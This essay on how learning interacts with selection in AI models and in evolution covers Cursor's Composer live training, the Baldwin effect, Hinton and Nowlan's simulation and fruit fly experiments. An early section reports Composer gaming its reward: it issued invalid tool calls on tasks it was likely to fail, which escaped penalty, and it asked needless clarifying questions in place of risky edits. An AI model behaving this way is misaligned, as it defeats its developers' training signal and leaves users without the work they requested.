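Live training can't produce such a model from nothing. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explains that people won't use a bad model and so won't supply any feedback. Cursor first trains Composer on simulated tasks, where it can attempt the same problem many times and failures waste only computing time. Composer's innate behavior therefore determines whether it gets any live experience to learn from.

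Users' reactions also taught Composer two ways to avoid penalties. The first was to issue invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The model has to issue a tool call in a set format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

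Composer also exploited a second, subtler loophole. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions were useful, but the reward didn't make asking less attractive as questions became more frequent. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

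Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by making no suggestion. This is intended, because a programmer loses little when a suggestion is missing. But someone who asks Composer to change a file gets nothing useful from a broken call or a needless question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in simulations, because users want their work done and each trick effectively becomes a bug report. They add that this requires the reward to capture what users want, which it did not in either case. The second loophole also complicates the A/B measure of edit persistence. If that measure is the share of a model's edits that persist, a model could raise it by declining risky edits, so Cursor would need to check the editing rate as well.

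### Is a five-hour checkpoint a lesson or a generation?

A new Composer checkpoint both carries changes learned through use and replaces an older version. The Price equation can still separate transmission from selection if someone records which versions Cursor compared.

Suppose the current checkpoint asks a clarifying question in 10% of tasks, and training raises the rate to 14%. If Cursor replaces every copy, a single lineage makes up the whole population before and after, so no shares change and the entire rise of 4 percentage points is transmission. Now suppose Cursor instead trains two candidates, which ask in 12% and 16% of tasks, gives each to half the users, and keeps the second. Transmission again adds 4 points, bringing the average to 14% during the test, and selection then adds 2, bringing it to 16%.

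Tests before deployment are harder to classify. A checkpoint that fails them never reaches a user, so the failure counts as selection only if the population includes candidates as well as deployed copies. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often checkpoints fail, so the strength of this selection is unknown. A test that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can also miss a slow trend. If every checkpoint edited 0.5% less often than its predecessor, each difference might pass as noise, but after a week of five-hour cycles the editing rate would be about 15% lower.

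Whether checkpoints count as learning or as generations also depends on which competition is being studied. Someone studying how Composer competes with Claude and GPT models for users can treat its checkpoints as learning within one lineage. Cursor could deploy about 270 of them in the roughly eight weeks between two Opus releases. Someone studying how Cursor chooses among checkpoints has to treat each one as a generation.

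Each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights, but the next named version may not. For Composer 2, the Cursor Research Team compared several base models and chose Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, which it then trained further on code and simulated tasks. Composer 2 apparently did not start from Composer 1.5's weights, which held whatever that model had learned from users. Cursor may have kept some of those lessons in other forms, such as corrected reward rules. Composer 2.5 uses the same Kimi checkpoint as its base, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, so it is unclear whether any live updates to Composer 2 carried over.

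### Memory that outlives the model

Stored memory can outlast the model that used it, which reverses the usual order, in which a design persists while individuals learn and die. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and other models from ChatGPT, it moved existing conversations, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users configure) to newer models by default (OpenAI). Learning stored in the weights is not carried over in this way, because OpenAI shuts down a customer's fine-tuned model together with its base model.

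Memory can also move from one company's system to another's. Anthropic offers a prompt that users can give another company's assistant to get a list of everything it has stored about them, which they can then import into Claude. The terminal version of Grok Build can import settings from Anthropic's Claude Code and continue past sessions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). As with Copilot's notes on a repository, a model can then use what a model from an unrelated lineage learned.

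In the earlier contest between a learner and a fixed agent, the learner won only if it lasted about 1.6 time constants. If it lost its memory when its model retired after 13 months, it would need a time constant below about eight months to win. If it lost its memory at every new Opus release, the limit on its time constant would be four to six weeks. Passing the memory intact to the next model removes this limit, because the new model doesn't start from scratch. Inherited memory also affects comparisons between models, since a new model with its predecessor's notes will probably do better than an equally good one without them.

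Memories don't always transfer intact. When Anthropic moved Claude's users to a new memory system, it let them export their old memories until 9 September 2026 in case something seemed to be missing, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Memories can also become outdated, so a successor may inherit errors. In June 2026, according to Thurrott, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's earlier saved memories often became stale or contradicted one another. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% with the new system, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

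### Where separation is still reasonable

Learning in context is so much faster than model replacement that treating the two timescales as separate is a good approximation. The slowest of the measured coding tasks took 17.7 minutes, while the six weeks between the closest Opus releases is more than 3,000 times as long. A modeler can therefore average an agent's performance over its sessions, including early mistakes, and use the result as the model's fitness.

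With live weight updates, it is less clear that learning is much faster than replacement. Each step takes five hours, and learning may need many steps to settle. If Composer needed 100, that would take three weeks, a large part of the interval between rival releases. Cursor hasn't published a settling time, so it is plausible but unproven that Composer's learning is much faster than its competition with other named models. Within Cursor's own sequence of checkpoints, learning is no faster than replacement, because it advances only when one checkpoint replaces another.

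A useful stored memory may take weeks or months to build, and the user may switch models in that time, so the usual assumption that learning is fast compared with replacement doesn't fit. Over a short enough period, a modeler could instead hold an old, slowly changing memory fixed and study competition among the models that could use it. This would suit a ChatGPT user with years of history better than a new user, whose memory changes with almost every conversation.

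Longer tasks may slow weight updates to nearer the pace of releases, because a model can't learn in five hours from the outcome of a task that takes a week. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user less often. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano said Cursor was trying to shorten its update cycle for the time being but would eventually have to lengthen it as tasks got longer.

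## The Baldwin effect and Hinton and Nowlan's model

Much of what a deployed system learns never reaches later versions, but it can still affect them. A version that learns its job quickly will keep more customers than one that never learns it, and developers will probably build on the faster learner. Biologists call this influence the *Baldwin effect*. Learning changes which inherited designs selection favors, even though offspring inherit nothing their parents learned.

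### The proposal of 1896

Three people proposed the idea independently in 1896: the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, the English psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn. Baldwin set it out in *A New Factor in Evolution* and called it organic selection.

Suppose some birds reach an island where the only food is a hard-shelled nut. Birds that can't learn to open it starve. Among the survivors, some have to work out every movement, while others hatch with a tendency to strike at shells, so they learn sooner and raise more chicks. Over many generations, selection favors birds that hatch with more of the skill, and opening nuts may eventually become an instinct. Practice didn't change any bird's genes, but learning kept the population alive and gave an advantage to birds born with part of the skill, which would have been useless to them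 if they couldn't learn the rest.

Baldwin later wrote a short statement of the idea in consultation with Lloyd Morgan and Osborn. In its German version, *Organische Selektion*, he stressed that learning's influence on evolution does not depend at all on the direct inheritance of acquired changes. In the Price equation, learning affects $w$, the number of offspring or copies. If $z$ measures innate behavior, learning adds nothing to $\Delta z$, the change in $z$ from parent to offspring or copy.

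James McKeen Cattell, in his *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*, thought it important that a trait could appear first as an individual adaptation and only later as a hereditary one. But he denied that this was a new factor. If the ability to adapt is itself inborn, he argued, chance variation and natural selection are still enough to explain the change. Cattell was right about the mechanism, and because it requires only variation and selection, the idea is compatible with ordinary genetics.

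The name "Baldwin effect" dates from 1953, when the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson used it in an essay that treated the effect as possible but probably uncommon. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, calls it a misnomer, partly because Baldwin was one of three discoverers and partly because it covers more than one effect. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, use the name only when learning helps individuals succeed and the learned behavior then becomes innate. Other writers use it for any influence of learning on selection. Much of the argument about the best-known model of the effect comes from this difference in definition.

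### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms with a small neural network of 20 possible connections. The network benefits the organism only if all 20 are set correctly, so a network with 19 correct settings is no more useful than one with none.

Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms, or alleles. Allele 1 gives the connection the right setting from birth, and allele 0 gives it the wrong one. Allele ? leaves a switch for the organism to set by learning. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, describe the procedure in enough detail to repeat it:

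1. Create 1,000 individuals. Draw each gene at random, with probability 0.25 for 1, 0.25 for 0 and 0.5 for ?.
2. Give each individual up to 1,000 learning trials. On every trial it sets all its switches at random. If this produces the one good network, it recognizes the success and stops.
3. Give an individual that succeeds on trial $g$ the fitness
$$w = 1 + 19\left(1 - \frac{g}{1000}\right).$$
An individual born with all 20 alleles correct gets 20, and one that never succeeds gets 1.
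4. Choose two different parents, each with probability proportional to its fitness, and a random cut point along the row of genes. The child takes the genes before the cut from one parent and those after it from the other. Repeat this 1,000 times to form the next generation.

The model has no mutation. A parent that succeeds on trial 400 has a fitness of 12.4, so it will probably have many more children than an individual that fails. But the children inherit its ? alleles without the settings it found, so they have to start guessing again. Every individual finishes learning before any of them reproduces, so the model has timescale separation built in. Learning time still affects selection, because an individual that takes more trials to succeed has lower fitness.

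The chance that a random individual starts with 20 correct alleles is

$$0.25^{20} \approx 9 \times 10^{-13},$$

which gives a population of 1,000 about one chance in a billion of containing such an individual. It is much easier to start without any *wrong* alleles. That has probability $0.75^{20} \approx 0.0032$, or about 3 individuals in 1,000, and only these can ever learn the answer. With 10 open switches there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so the chance of success within 1,000 trials is

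$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.62.$$

Multiplying the last two results gives about two successful learners in the first generation, which matches Belew's (1990) estimate in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*. This is too high because individuals without a 0 have more ? alleles than usual, 13.3 on average. Harvey (1993) allowed for this in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* and found an average of 0.56 successful learners, with a 57% chance that the first generation contains none. Even so, learning improves the odds of an early success from one in a billion to nearly even.

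### How a spike becomes a slope

Without learning, a graph of fitness against genotype would be flat except for a single spike at the correct genotype. Selection can't guide a population toward the spike, because being close to it brings no advantage.

Learning changes this for every genotype made up only of 1s and ?s. With $q$ open switches, each trial succeeds with probability $2^{-q}$. If a failure counts as 1,000 trials, the expected number of trials is $2^q\left[1 - (1 - 2^{-q})^{1000}\right]$, and the expected fitness is therefore

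$$F(q) = 20 - \frac{19}{1000}\, 2^q \left[1 - (1 - 2^{-q})^{1000}\right].$$

The table uses Harvey's calculated values. Its last column shows how much fitter an individual would be, on average, if one of its open switches had been correct from birth.

| Open switches | Chance of learning the answer | Expected fitness | Gain from one fewer open switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 1% |
| 14 | 6% | 1.57 | 35% |
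| 12 | 22% | 3.14 | 58% |
| 10 | 62% | 7.87 | 48% |
| 8 | 98% | 15.23 | 15% |
| 6 | Nearly 100% | 18.78 | 3% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | 19.70 | 0.8% |
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 19.96 | 0.2% |

Fitness rises steeply as the number of open switches falls from 14 to 8, so selection strongly favors individuals that have less to learn. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

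The comparison slightly overstates how much learning helps. A single 0 makes success impossible, so an individual with one 0 is no fitter than an individual with nine. Only individuals with no 0s are on the slope, and they make up just 3 in 1,000 of the starting population. Learning doesn't help the other 997, but they supply genes when they mate with a successful learner.

The fitness slope is almost level near the top. An individual with four open switches needs only 16 trials on average, which reduces its fitness very little, so selection only weakly favors replacing the remaining ? alleles.

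### What the original run showed

In the run that Hinton and Nowlan published, the wrong alleles disappeared quickly, the correct ones spread, and many ? alleles remained. In *Cooperation as well as learning*, a commentary on their paper, Houghton (2024) gives the proportions after 20 generations as about 55% correct alleles and 45% ?, with little change afterwards. Twenty generations contain 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the roughly one million possible combinations of 20 settings. Hinton and Nowlan reported that an evolutionary search without learning never solved the problem.

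Belew repeated the simulation and explained its timing. At first, successful learners have little effect because they mate with ordinary individuals and nearly all their children inherit a 0. When two successful learners mate, they can have children without any 0s, and within a few generations individuals without 0s make up most of the population. Selection then begins to replace ? alleles with correct ones, which produces most of the rise in average fitness. Progress later almost stops, and in Belew's run about 30% of alleles were still ? after 500 generations.

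Harvey showed that the ? alleles often never disappear, whereas Belew thought they were still declining very slowly toward zero. Within about ten generations of the first successful learner's appearance, half or more of all genes in the population typically descend from it, so any ? alleles it carries spread along with its correct ones. After that, selection is so weak that chance largely determines which allele takes over at each gene. If every individual has a ? at the same gene, the correct allele is lost for good, because the model has no mutation to restore it. By generation 500, this had happened at one or more genes in 19 of Harvey's 20 runs.

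At the end of Harvey's runs, ? alleles made up only 6% to 20% of the total, and he could not explain why Hinton and Nowlan's original model had so many. He suggested that a quirk in the program might be responsible, or that the hand-drawn published graph was meant only as a rough indication.

### Fontanari and Santos's objection

Fontanari and Santos argue that the original simulation and its replications showed only that selection favors the ability to learn, which isn't very surprising. To them, the Baldwin effect means that the learned behavior becomes innate, so the ? alleles must also disappear. On the broader definition used here, the original run shows a Baldwin effect because learning determined which genotypes spread, but the run doesn't settle whether any of them would ever stop relying on learning.

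To find out, they ran the simulation between 100,000 and 100 million times for each setting and followed each run until all individuals were identical or the correct genotype had become impossible. With the original settings, the correct genotype took over the whole population in 16.7% of runs. The takeover took 2,026 generations on average, about a hundred times as long as the early burst of progress in the original graph. In the other runs, a wrong or unset allele took over at one or more genes.

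For a population without learning, they estimate the probability of success at about 1 in 10 million. They measured how often non-learners succeeded when more than 34% of the alleles were correct at the start, fitted a curve to the results and extrapolated it down to 25%. The estimate is therefore uncertain, but learning would still have an enormous advantage if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

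A fairer comparison reduces that advantage. Without learning, a ? helps no more than a 0, so a non-learning population that starts with the original mixture has useless alleles at three-quarters of its genes. Santos and colleagues instead started non-learners with half 1s and half 0s, as if each ? had been randomly set to 1 or 0 before birth.

| Starting alleles | Learning | Chance that the correct genotype takes over | Average time when it does |
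|---|---|---|---|
| 25% correct, 25% wrong, 50% ? | Up to 1,000 trials | 0.167 | 2,026 generations |
| 25% correct, 25% wrong, 50% ? | None | About 1 in 10 million (extrapolated) | Not given |
| 50% correct, 50% wrong | None | 0.172 | 174 generations |

A population of learners is no better than this third population at making the behavior innate, and it is much slower. But the learners usually have the good network early, within a few dozen generations, even if they have to rediscover part of it in each generation.

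The same change of starting mixture settles a dispute about mating. Hinton and Nowlan argued that without learning, a correct individual would leave fewer than one correct child on average, because mating would break up its genes. Suppose the correct parent supplies the genes before the cut. The child is correct only if the other parent has a 1 at every gene after it. If half of all alleles are correct, the chance of this, averaged over the 19 possible cuts, is

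$$\frac{1}{19}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \cdots + \frac{1}{2^{19}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{19}.$$

The correct parent mates about 20 times in each role, so it has about two correct children and its genotype spreads. Santos and colleagues conclude that Hinton and Nowlan were wrong. But if only a quarter of alleles are correct, as in the mixture Hinton and Nowlan used with learners, the fractions in the sum become $1/4$, $1/16$ and so on. The chance that a child is correct then falls to about $1/57$, and the expected number of correct children is only about 0.7. Hinton and Nowlan's claim is therefore true for that mixture but false for an even split of correct and incorrect alleles.

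Fontanari and Santos also found that learning can *lower* the odds when nearly half of the alleles are correct at the start and ? alleles are rare. This is probably because individuals with a few ? alleles do almost as well as those with the correct genotype and can take over before the correct genotype does.

The number of trials also affects whether the behavior becomes innate. Belew remarked that Hinton and Nowlan chose their numbers carefully, since 1,000 trials nearly match the 1,024 combinations of 10 switches. Fontanari and Santos found that 1,000 is well above the best value for making the behavior innate, which is about $2^{0.4 \times 20} = 256$. With far fewer trials, hardly any individuals learn the behavior, and with far more, learning is so easy that being born with it brings almost no advantage.

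When they let individuals inherit different limits between 1 and 2,000, selection favored high ones. This partly reflects the fitness formula, which divides $g$ by the individual's own limit. An individual that succeeds on trial 100 gets a fitness of 12.6 if its limit is 256 and 18.1 if its limit is 1,000. The cost of running an AI agent depends on how many attempts it makes, not on its limit, so this result may not carry over.

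### Does the problem have to be a needle in a haystack?

Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that the effect is useful only where evolution would be difficult without learning, and they called their single spike an extreme case. Fontanari and Santos doubt that such cases exist in nature, because complex organs usually evolved from simpler ones that were already useful. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes an earlier model in which plasticity sped up evolution toward a sharp peak but slowed it toward a bell-shaped one.

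The fitness landscape need not have a single spike. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, studied a problem in which following small improvements leads away from the best design. A design is a string of $n$ bits, divided into blocks of $k$. Counting from the left, each completed block of 1s scores $k$ points, but each 1 in the first incomplete block lowers the score. With $k = 4$, the block 0000 scores 3, 0001 scores 2, 0011 scores 1 and 0111 scores 0, but 1111 scores 4 and makes the next block count.

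Their simplest algorithm keeps one design, copies it with random changes and accepts the copy if it scores at least as well. Without learning, a design stuck at 0000 can escape only if all four bits change at once. Learning here means repeatedly making the best single-bit change before the design is scored. It turns 0001 and 0011 back into 0000, so all three designs score 3 and inherited changes can move the design freely among them. One more inherited change, from 0011 to 0111, lets learning reach 1111. Benito and colleagues proved that the expected number of rounds grows as $n^{k+1}$ without learning but only as $n^2$ with it, whatever $k$ is.

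However, if every learning step requires testing all $n$ possible changes, the total number of tests with learning grows as $n^4$. Learning is then worse than no learning for $k = 2$, equal for $k = 3$ and better for longer blocks. The behavior also doesn't become fully innate. Because learning doesn't reduce a design's fitness, a block that is one bit short of complete scores as well as a complete one, and many blocks stay that way.

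Benito and colleagues also tested graph problems, including finding the largest set of points with no two connected. On one collection of large random graphs, the average set found contained 42.1 points with learning and 30.7 without. Both methods were limited to 40,000 evaluations, but that limit didn't count the work done during learning.

Cooperation, like learning, can give a partial design some credit. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation in a simulation of 1,024 agents, each with 20 genes that can only be 1 or 0. At the start, 30% of the genes are 1s. The agents form groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each gene, at least one member has a 1. Groups that fail reshuffle, up to 20 times, and members of groups that succeed early are up to 20 times as likely to become parents.

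A single agent has about 3 chances in 100 billion of starting with all 20 correct genes, but on average about one of the first 256 groups succeeds. The average number of correct genes rose quickly to 16 and then slowly toward 20, because a group whose agents each have 16 correct genes already succeeds 97% of the time, which leaves little for selection to improve. When Houghton gave an advantage within successful groups to agents that could succeed alone, the average quickly reached 20. He calls the model simple to the point of caricature, and it works only if agents with different parts of an ability can combine them. AI agents in a team often can, so an operator who keeps whole teams for their joint results may also keep designs that couldn't do the job alone.

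### Which premises AI development meets

AI developers rarely face a pure needle-in-a-haystack problem. They test a model on many tasks and can tell 40% success from 60%, and training rewards small improvements. A single task can come closer, such as when a program fails its tests until several separate changes are all correct. If an agent can try different combinations of changes, its design can succeed even when its first attempt fails.

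Hinton and Nowlan note in a footnote that their organisms must also be able to recognize success before the Baldwin effect can begin. Coding agents often have this ability because they can run tests. But recognition can be wrong, as it was when Composer's reward favored needless questions over risky edits. If learners stop at a false success, selection favors designs that reach it sooner.

In the model, learning and genes act on the same 20 connections. Learning through weight updates is similar. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), for example, a genetic algorithm sets a network's initial weights and gradient descent then adjusts them. Most agents match the model poorly because they learn through context or stored memory instead. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a close match isn't necessary. A gene could influence the probabilities of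 many connections, and learning would still help selection. The important condition is that some possible change to the inherited design would reduce the amount left to learn. Belew adds that real learning may be unable to reach some settings. For example, a neural network can learn to ignore an existing connection but usually can't create a new one.

For a learned behavior to become innate, the behavior worth learning must also stay the same. Hinton and Nowlan distinguish their argument from the more common one that learning helps in unpredictable conditions. A habit of running the tests before submitting a change could become innate because it is useful almost everywhere, but a rule that three files in one repository must share a version number probably never will, because it is useless outside that repository.

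AI development clearly meets the premise that a trial takes far fewer resources than a new individual. Santos and colleagues calculated that 1,000 learners with 1,000 trials each make about as much progress as 100,000 non-learners, so ten trials contribute about as much as one new organism. A coding agent can make another attempt within minutes, while a new named model takes weeks or months.

The comparison with AI systems is weakest for reproduction. Hinton and Nowlan's population makes new combinations of genes by mating, which exact copying cannot do. If the simulated population only copied itself, it would probably end up as copies of one early learner, with the same switches still open. Developers of AI systems therefore have to supply the variants that need less learning. They may do so deliberately, after noticing what agents repeatedly have to work out, in which case the improvement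 comes as much from design as from selection.

There is little direct evidence for the effect in modern AI systems. Ku and colleagues leave it for future work on transformers. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) looks for it in evolved chess programs and describes earlier computer demonstrations as confined to toy problems. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) uses evolution for some layers of a network and reinforcement learning for others, but cautions that this division alone does not demonstrate a Baldwin effect. A convincing experiment would select some lineages on their performance after learning and others on their performance at release, giving both groups the same supply of new variants. It would then remove all memories and weight updates acquired during use and compare the successors' innate behavior.

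## When learning hides differences from selection

Learning can also weaken selection. If a poor design can learn to perform as well as a good one, selection on performance will hardly favor the good one. This is called the *hiding effect*. The opposite is the *guiding effect*, in which learning increases a better design's advantage or makes it visible to selection for the first time, as it did for Hinton and Nowlan's organisms when they had few switches left to set.

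Moving between sun and shade may hide differences in animals' heat tolerance from selection. By choosing where to sit, an animal with poor heat tolerance can keep its body at a safe temperature, which reduces selection for better tolerance. Santos and colleagues mention one coauthor's conjecture that this behavior has caused inherited differences between populations at different latitudes to fade.

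### The proportional gain from learning

Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, give a criterion for telling the two effects apart. Let $f(x)$ be the fitness of a design with inherited trait value $x$ if it cannot learn, and $f_l(x)$ its fitness if it can. The gain function is

$$g(x) = \frac{f_l(x)}{f(x)}.$$

For two designs A and B, it follows that

$$\frac{f_l(B)}{f_l(A)} = \frac{f(B)}{f(A)} \times \frac{g(B)}{g(A)}.$$

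If B is innately fitter than A, learning strengthens selection for B when it raises B's fitness by a larger percentage than A's, and weakens it when it raises B's fitness by a smaller percentage. Suppose A has an innate fitness of 1 and B has 2, and each starts with half the population.

| Effect of learning | Fitness of A and B | Ratio | B's share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1 and 2 | 2 | 66.7% |
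| Adds 4 to each | 5 and 6 | 1.2 | 54.5% |
| Adds 2 to A and 3 to B | 3 and 5 | 1.67 | 62.5% |
| Doubles both | 2 and 4 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Leaves A at 1 and raises B to 8 | 1 and 8 | 8 | 88.9% |

In the third row, B gains more fitness than A in absolute terms, but selection still weakens because A's fitness triples while B's increases only 2.5-fold.

Paenke and colleagues prove the same result for a population of any size. Learning moves the average trait value further toward the optimum in one generation if $g$ rises across the whole range of trait values present, and less far if $g$ falls. Their 2009 proof doesn't need the symmetric trait distribution or the approximation that a 2007 version of the criterion required. It assumes that individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness and that fitness rises steadily with the trait. The prediction is exact for only one generation, because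 after that the learners and non-learners have different trait values.

Learning that improves everyone's trait by the same amount often hides differences from selection. In one of their examples, fitness follows an S-shaped curve, $f(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and learning adds 0.25 to everyone's trait. An individual that starts at −3 gains 0.013 in fitness, and one that starts at −1 gains 0.052, four times as much. But the first gain is 27% and the second only 19%, so the relative difference in fitness shrinks and selection weakens, even though the curve is getting steeper there. Learning that adds a fixed amount hides differences wherever the slope of $\ln f$ falls as $z$ increases, which on this curve is everywhere.

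Paenke and colleagues let better individuals learn more by adding $e^x$ instead of 0.25. The criterion then predicted that learning would speed up evolution until the trait reached 0.14 and slow it down afterwards. The simulated learners reached 0.14 in generation 184, but their lead over non-learners had peaked 25 generations earlier, so the prediction was close but not exact.

### Easy learning and its costs

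Daniel Papaj's model of insects adapting to a new host plant shows how much learning can hide inherited differences from selection. Each insect inherits a response $x$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and its response approaches 1 as it learns. Fitness depends on the average response over the insect's whole life, so early mistakes reduce it. Without learning, two insects that inherit responses of 0.25 and 0.75 have fitnesses of 0.44 and 0.94, a ratio of 2.1. With 100 learning trials at the rate that Paenke and colleagues use to illustrate the model, both fitnesses exceed 0.98 and the ratio falls to 1.014, so selection favors the second insect only very slightly.

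Higher learning costs can restore the difference. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, distinguishes the energy a learner uses, the time it spends performing poorly, and the damage its mistakes do. If design $i$ starts with behavior $I$ and learns behavior $J$, its fitness is

$$F(i) = f(J) - C(I, J),$$

where $C$ is the total cost of getting from one to the other. Suppose $J$ is worth 10 and two designs have innate fitnesses of 2 and 4. If learning is free, both score 10 and selection can't tell them apart. If it costs the weaker design 3 and the stronger design 1, they score 7 and 9, a ratio of 1.29, which is still below the innate ratio of 2. Learning strengthens selection only if the weaker design pays much more. At costs of 6 and 1, for example, the scores are 4 and 9 and the ratio is 2.25.

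Mayley assumes that learning and selection improve performance on the same task and that some genotype could produce the learned behavior from birth. The timing of the assessment also matters. A test that scores individuals only after they have finished learning leaves out the time they wasted and the errors they made, while a score that accumulates from birth includes both. An AI benchmark that gives each agent a full memory before it starts is therefore more likely to hide innate differences than a customer's trial that begins with an empty one.

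In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork found that simulated networks evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, and more slowly with none or too much. Fontanari and Santos found a similar pattern in how often the correct behavior became innate in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

In the same model, learning can switch from guiding selection to hiding differences from it. Far from the solution, every non-learner has a fitness of 1, so only learning creates fitness differences for selection to act on. At the last step, a non-learner with the complete genotype is 20 times as fit as one that lacks a single correct setting. If the second individual can learn that setting, the ratio falls to 1.002. Paenke and colleagues present the model as a case of guiding, but they analyze complete genotypes separately, so their comparison leaves out this last step.

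### Does learning usually speed evolution up?

In 2000 Lauren Ancel challenged the general claim that plasticity speeds evolution, which she called the Baldwin expediting effect. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, group her with writers who argue that learning makes selection on innate behavior less effective, because it lets individuals behave well whatever their genes. They add that her model, like Mayley's, predicts that learning can either speed or slow evolution, depending on the model's assumptions about fitness and the limits on learning.

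The slowdown can arise when fitness follows a bell curve. Suppose fitness is $e^{-x^2/2s^2}$ at distance $x$ from the optimum, and a plastic individual's behavior varies randomly around its inherited value with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging fitness over this variation gives a wider bell curve, with $s^2 + \sigma^2$ in place of $s^2$. For a small inherited step toward the optimum, the proportional gain in fitness per unit distance falls from $x/s^2$ to $x/(s^2 + \sigma^2)$, so selection is half as strong when $\sigma = s$.

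*The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* cites a model in which plasticity sped up evolution on the curve $e^{-x^4}$, which has a flatter top and steeper sides. A likely reason is that non-plastic individuals near the top all have nearly the same fitness, whereas plastic ones sometimes stray onto the steep sides, and those furthest from the center do so most often.

Hiding differences from selection can also help a population leave a mediocre design. If learning reduces that design's advantage over similar ones, inherited changes that would otherwise be harmful can persist long enough to lead to a better design. This happened in the block problem that Benito and colleagues studied. Paenke and colleagues note that their criterion can't predict how long this takes, because it describes a population's average movement, and reaching the better design depends on rare events.

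Santos and colleagues object that a population may not need learning to guide it. Their 1,000 non-learners, starting with equal numbers of correct and incorrect alleles, evolved the innate behavior about as often as Hinton and Nowlan's learners. They estimate that the correct genotype would almost always take over in a population of about 10,000 non-learners, even though 10,000 is only 1% of the number of possible genotypes. The result also held when they replaced the single cut between parents' genes with a more general model of mixing, as long as mixing was not too frequent.

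They also corrected an earlier calculation by Fontanari and Ronny Meir for a population that copies itself without mating. For a population that starts with a quarter of its alleles correct, the old calculation gave about 500 million generations and the corrected one gives 15. The old calculation tracked the average frequency of correct alleles as if genes were reshuffled at random every generation, which would break up the successful combination. Exact copying keeps the combination together, and its share at first grows about twentyfold per generation.

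Copies of an AI version are also exact, so a good version can spread this fast without any learning. But the calculation assumes an infinite population, which contains every possible genotype from the start. Companies choose among a few dozen versions, and selection can only spread designs that someone has already built.

### Fruit flies selected in two directions

Mery and Kawecki tested the effect of learning in live fruit flies. They let the flies lay eggs on two jellies, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice, during three consecutive three-hour periods. In some populations they bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the pineapple jelly, and in others only from eggs laid on the orange jelly. They normally used eggs from the third period.

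Half of these populations had a chance to learn. During the first period, the experimenters added quinine, which tastes bitter to flies, to the jelly they were selecting against. They then replaced that jelly with fresh jelly, so a fly could avoid the wrong fruit later only by remembering the taste. Each of the four treatments began with eight separate populations of 150 adults per generation. To measure innate preference, Mery and Kawecki tested flies that had never been exposed to quinine.

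| Fruit favored by selection | Eggs laid on it at the start | After 23 generations without quinine | After 23 generations with quinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

The chance to learn led to the evolution of a stronger innate preference for pineapple and a weaker one for orange. Both differences were statistically significant at generation 23 (P = 0.024 for pineapple and 0.045 for orange). An accidental insecticide poisoning then killed 14 of the 39 remaining populations, including controls. At generation 46 the orange difference was still significant. The pineapple difference was not significant in the main test (P = 0.20), but it was in an analysis that included the second egg-laying period. All four surviving pineapple populations that had been exposed to quinine also preferred pineapple more than any that had not.

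Paenke and colleagues attribute the reversal to the flies' initial preferences. Flies selected for pineapple initially preferred the wrong fruit, while flies selected for orange already preferred the right one. Learning may help most at an intermediate preference, because flies with a strong preference for the wrong fruit rarely sample the other, and flies that already choose correctly have little left to learn. The gain function would then rise for the first group and fall for the second. A simulation with such a gain function reproduced the effect in both directions, but Paenke and colleagues had chosen the function's shape to fit the fly results, so the simulation shows only that the explanation is possible.

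Mery and Kawecki discuss other explanations. Quinine might have harmed the eggs of flies that touched it, which would have added selection against the wrong fruit, although the researchers saw no such harm. Flies also like to lay eggs where others have laid, so learning might have helped flies that preferred pineapple by bringing the rest of the population to pineapple too.

None of these explanations fully accounts for an odd result in the pineapple populations. After generations of training against orange, they showed no detectable response to that training in the third period, when the experimenters collected the eggs. Mery and Kawecki suggest that a small minority may have learned, or that the response was stronger early in the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that the opportunity to learn changed how innate preferences evolved, but the reason remains uncertain.

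### Chess agents that learn during a game

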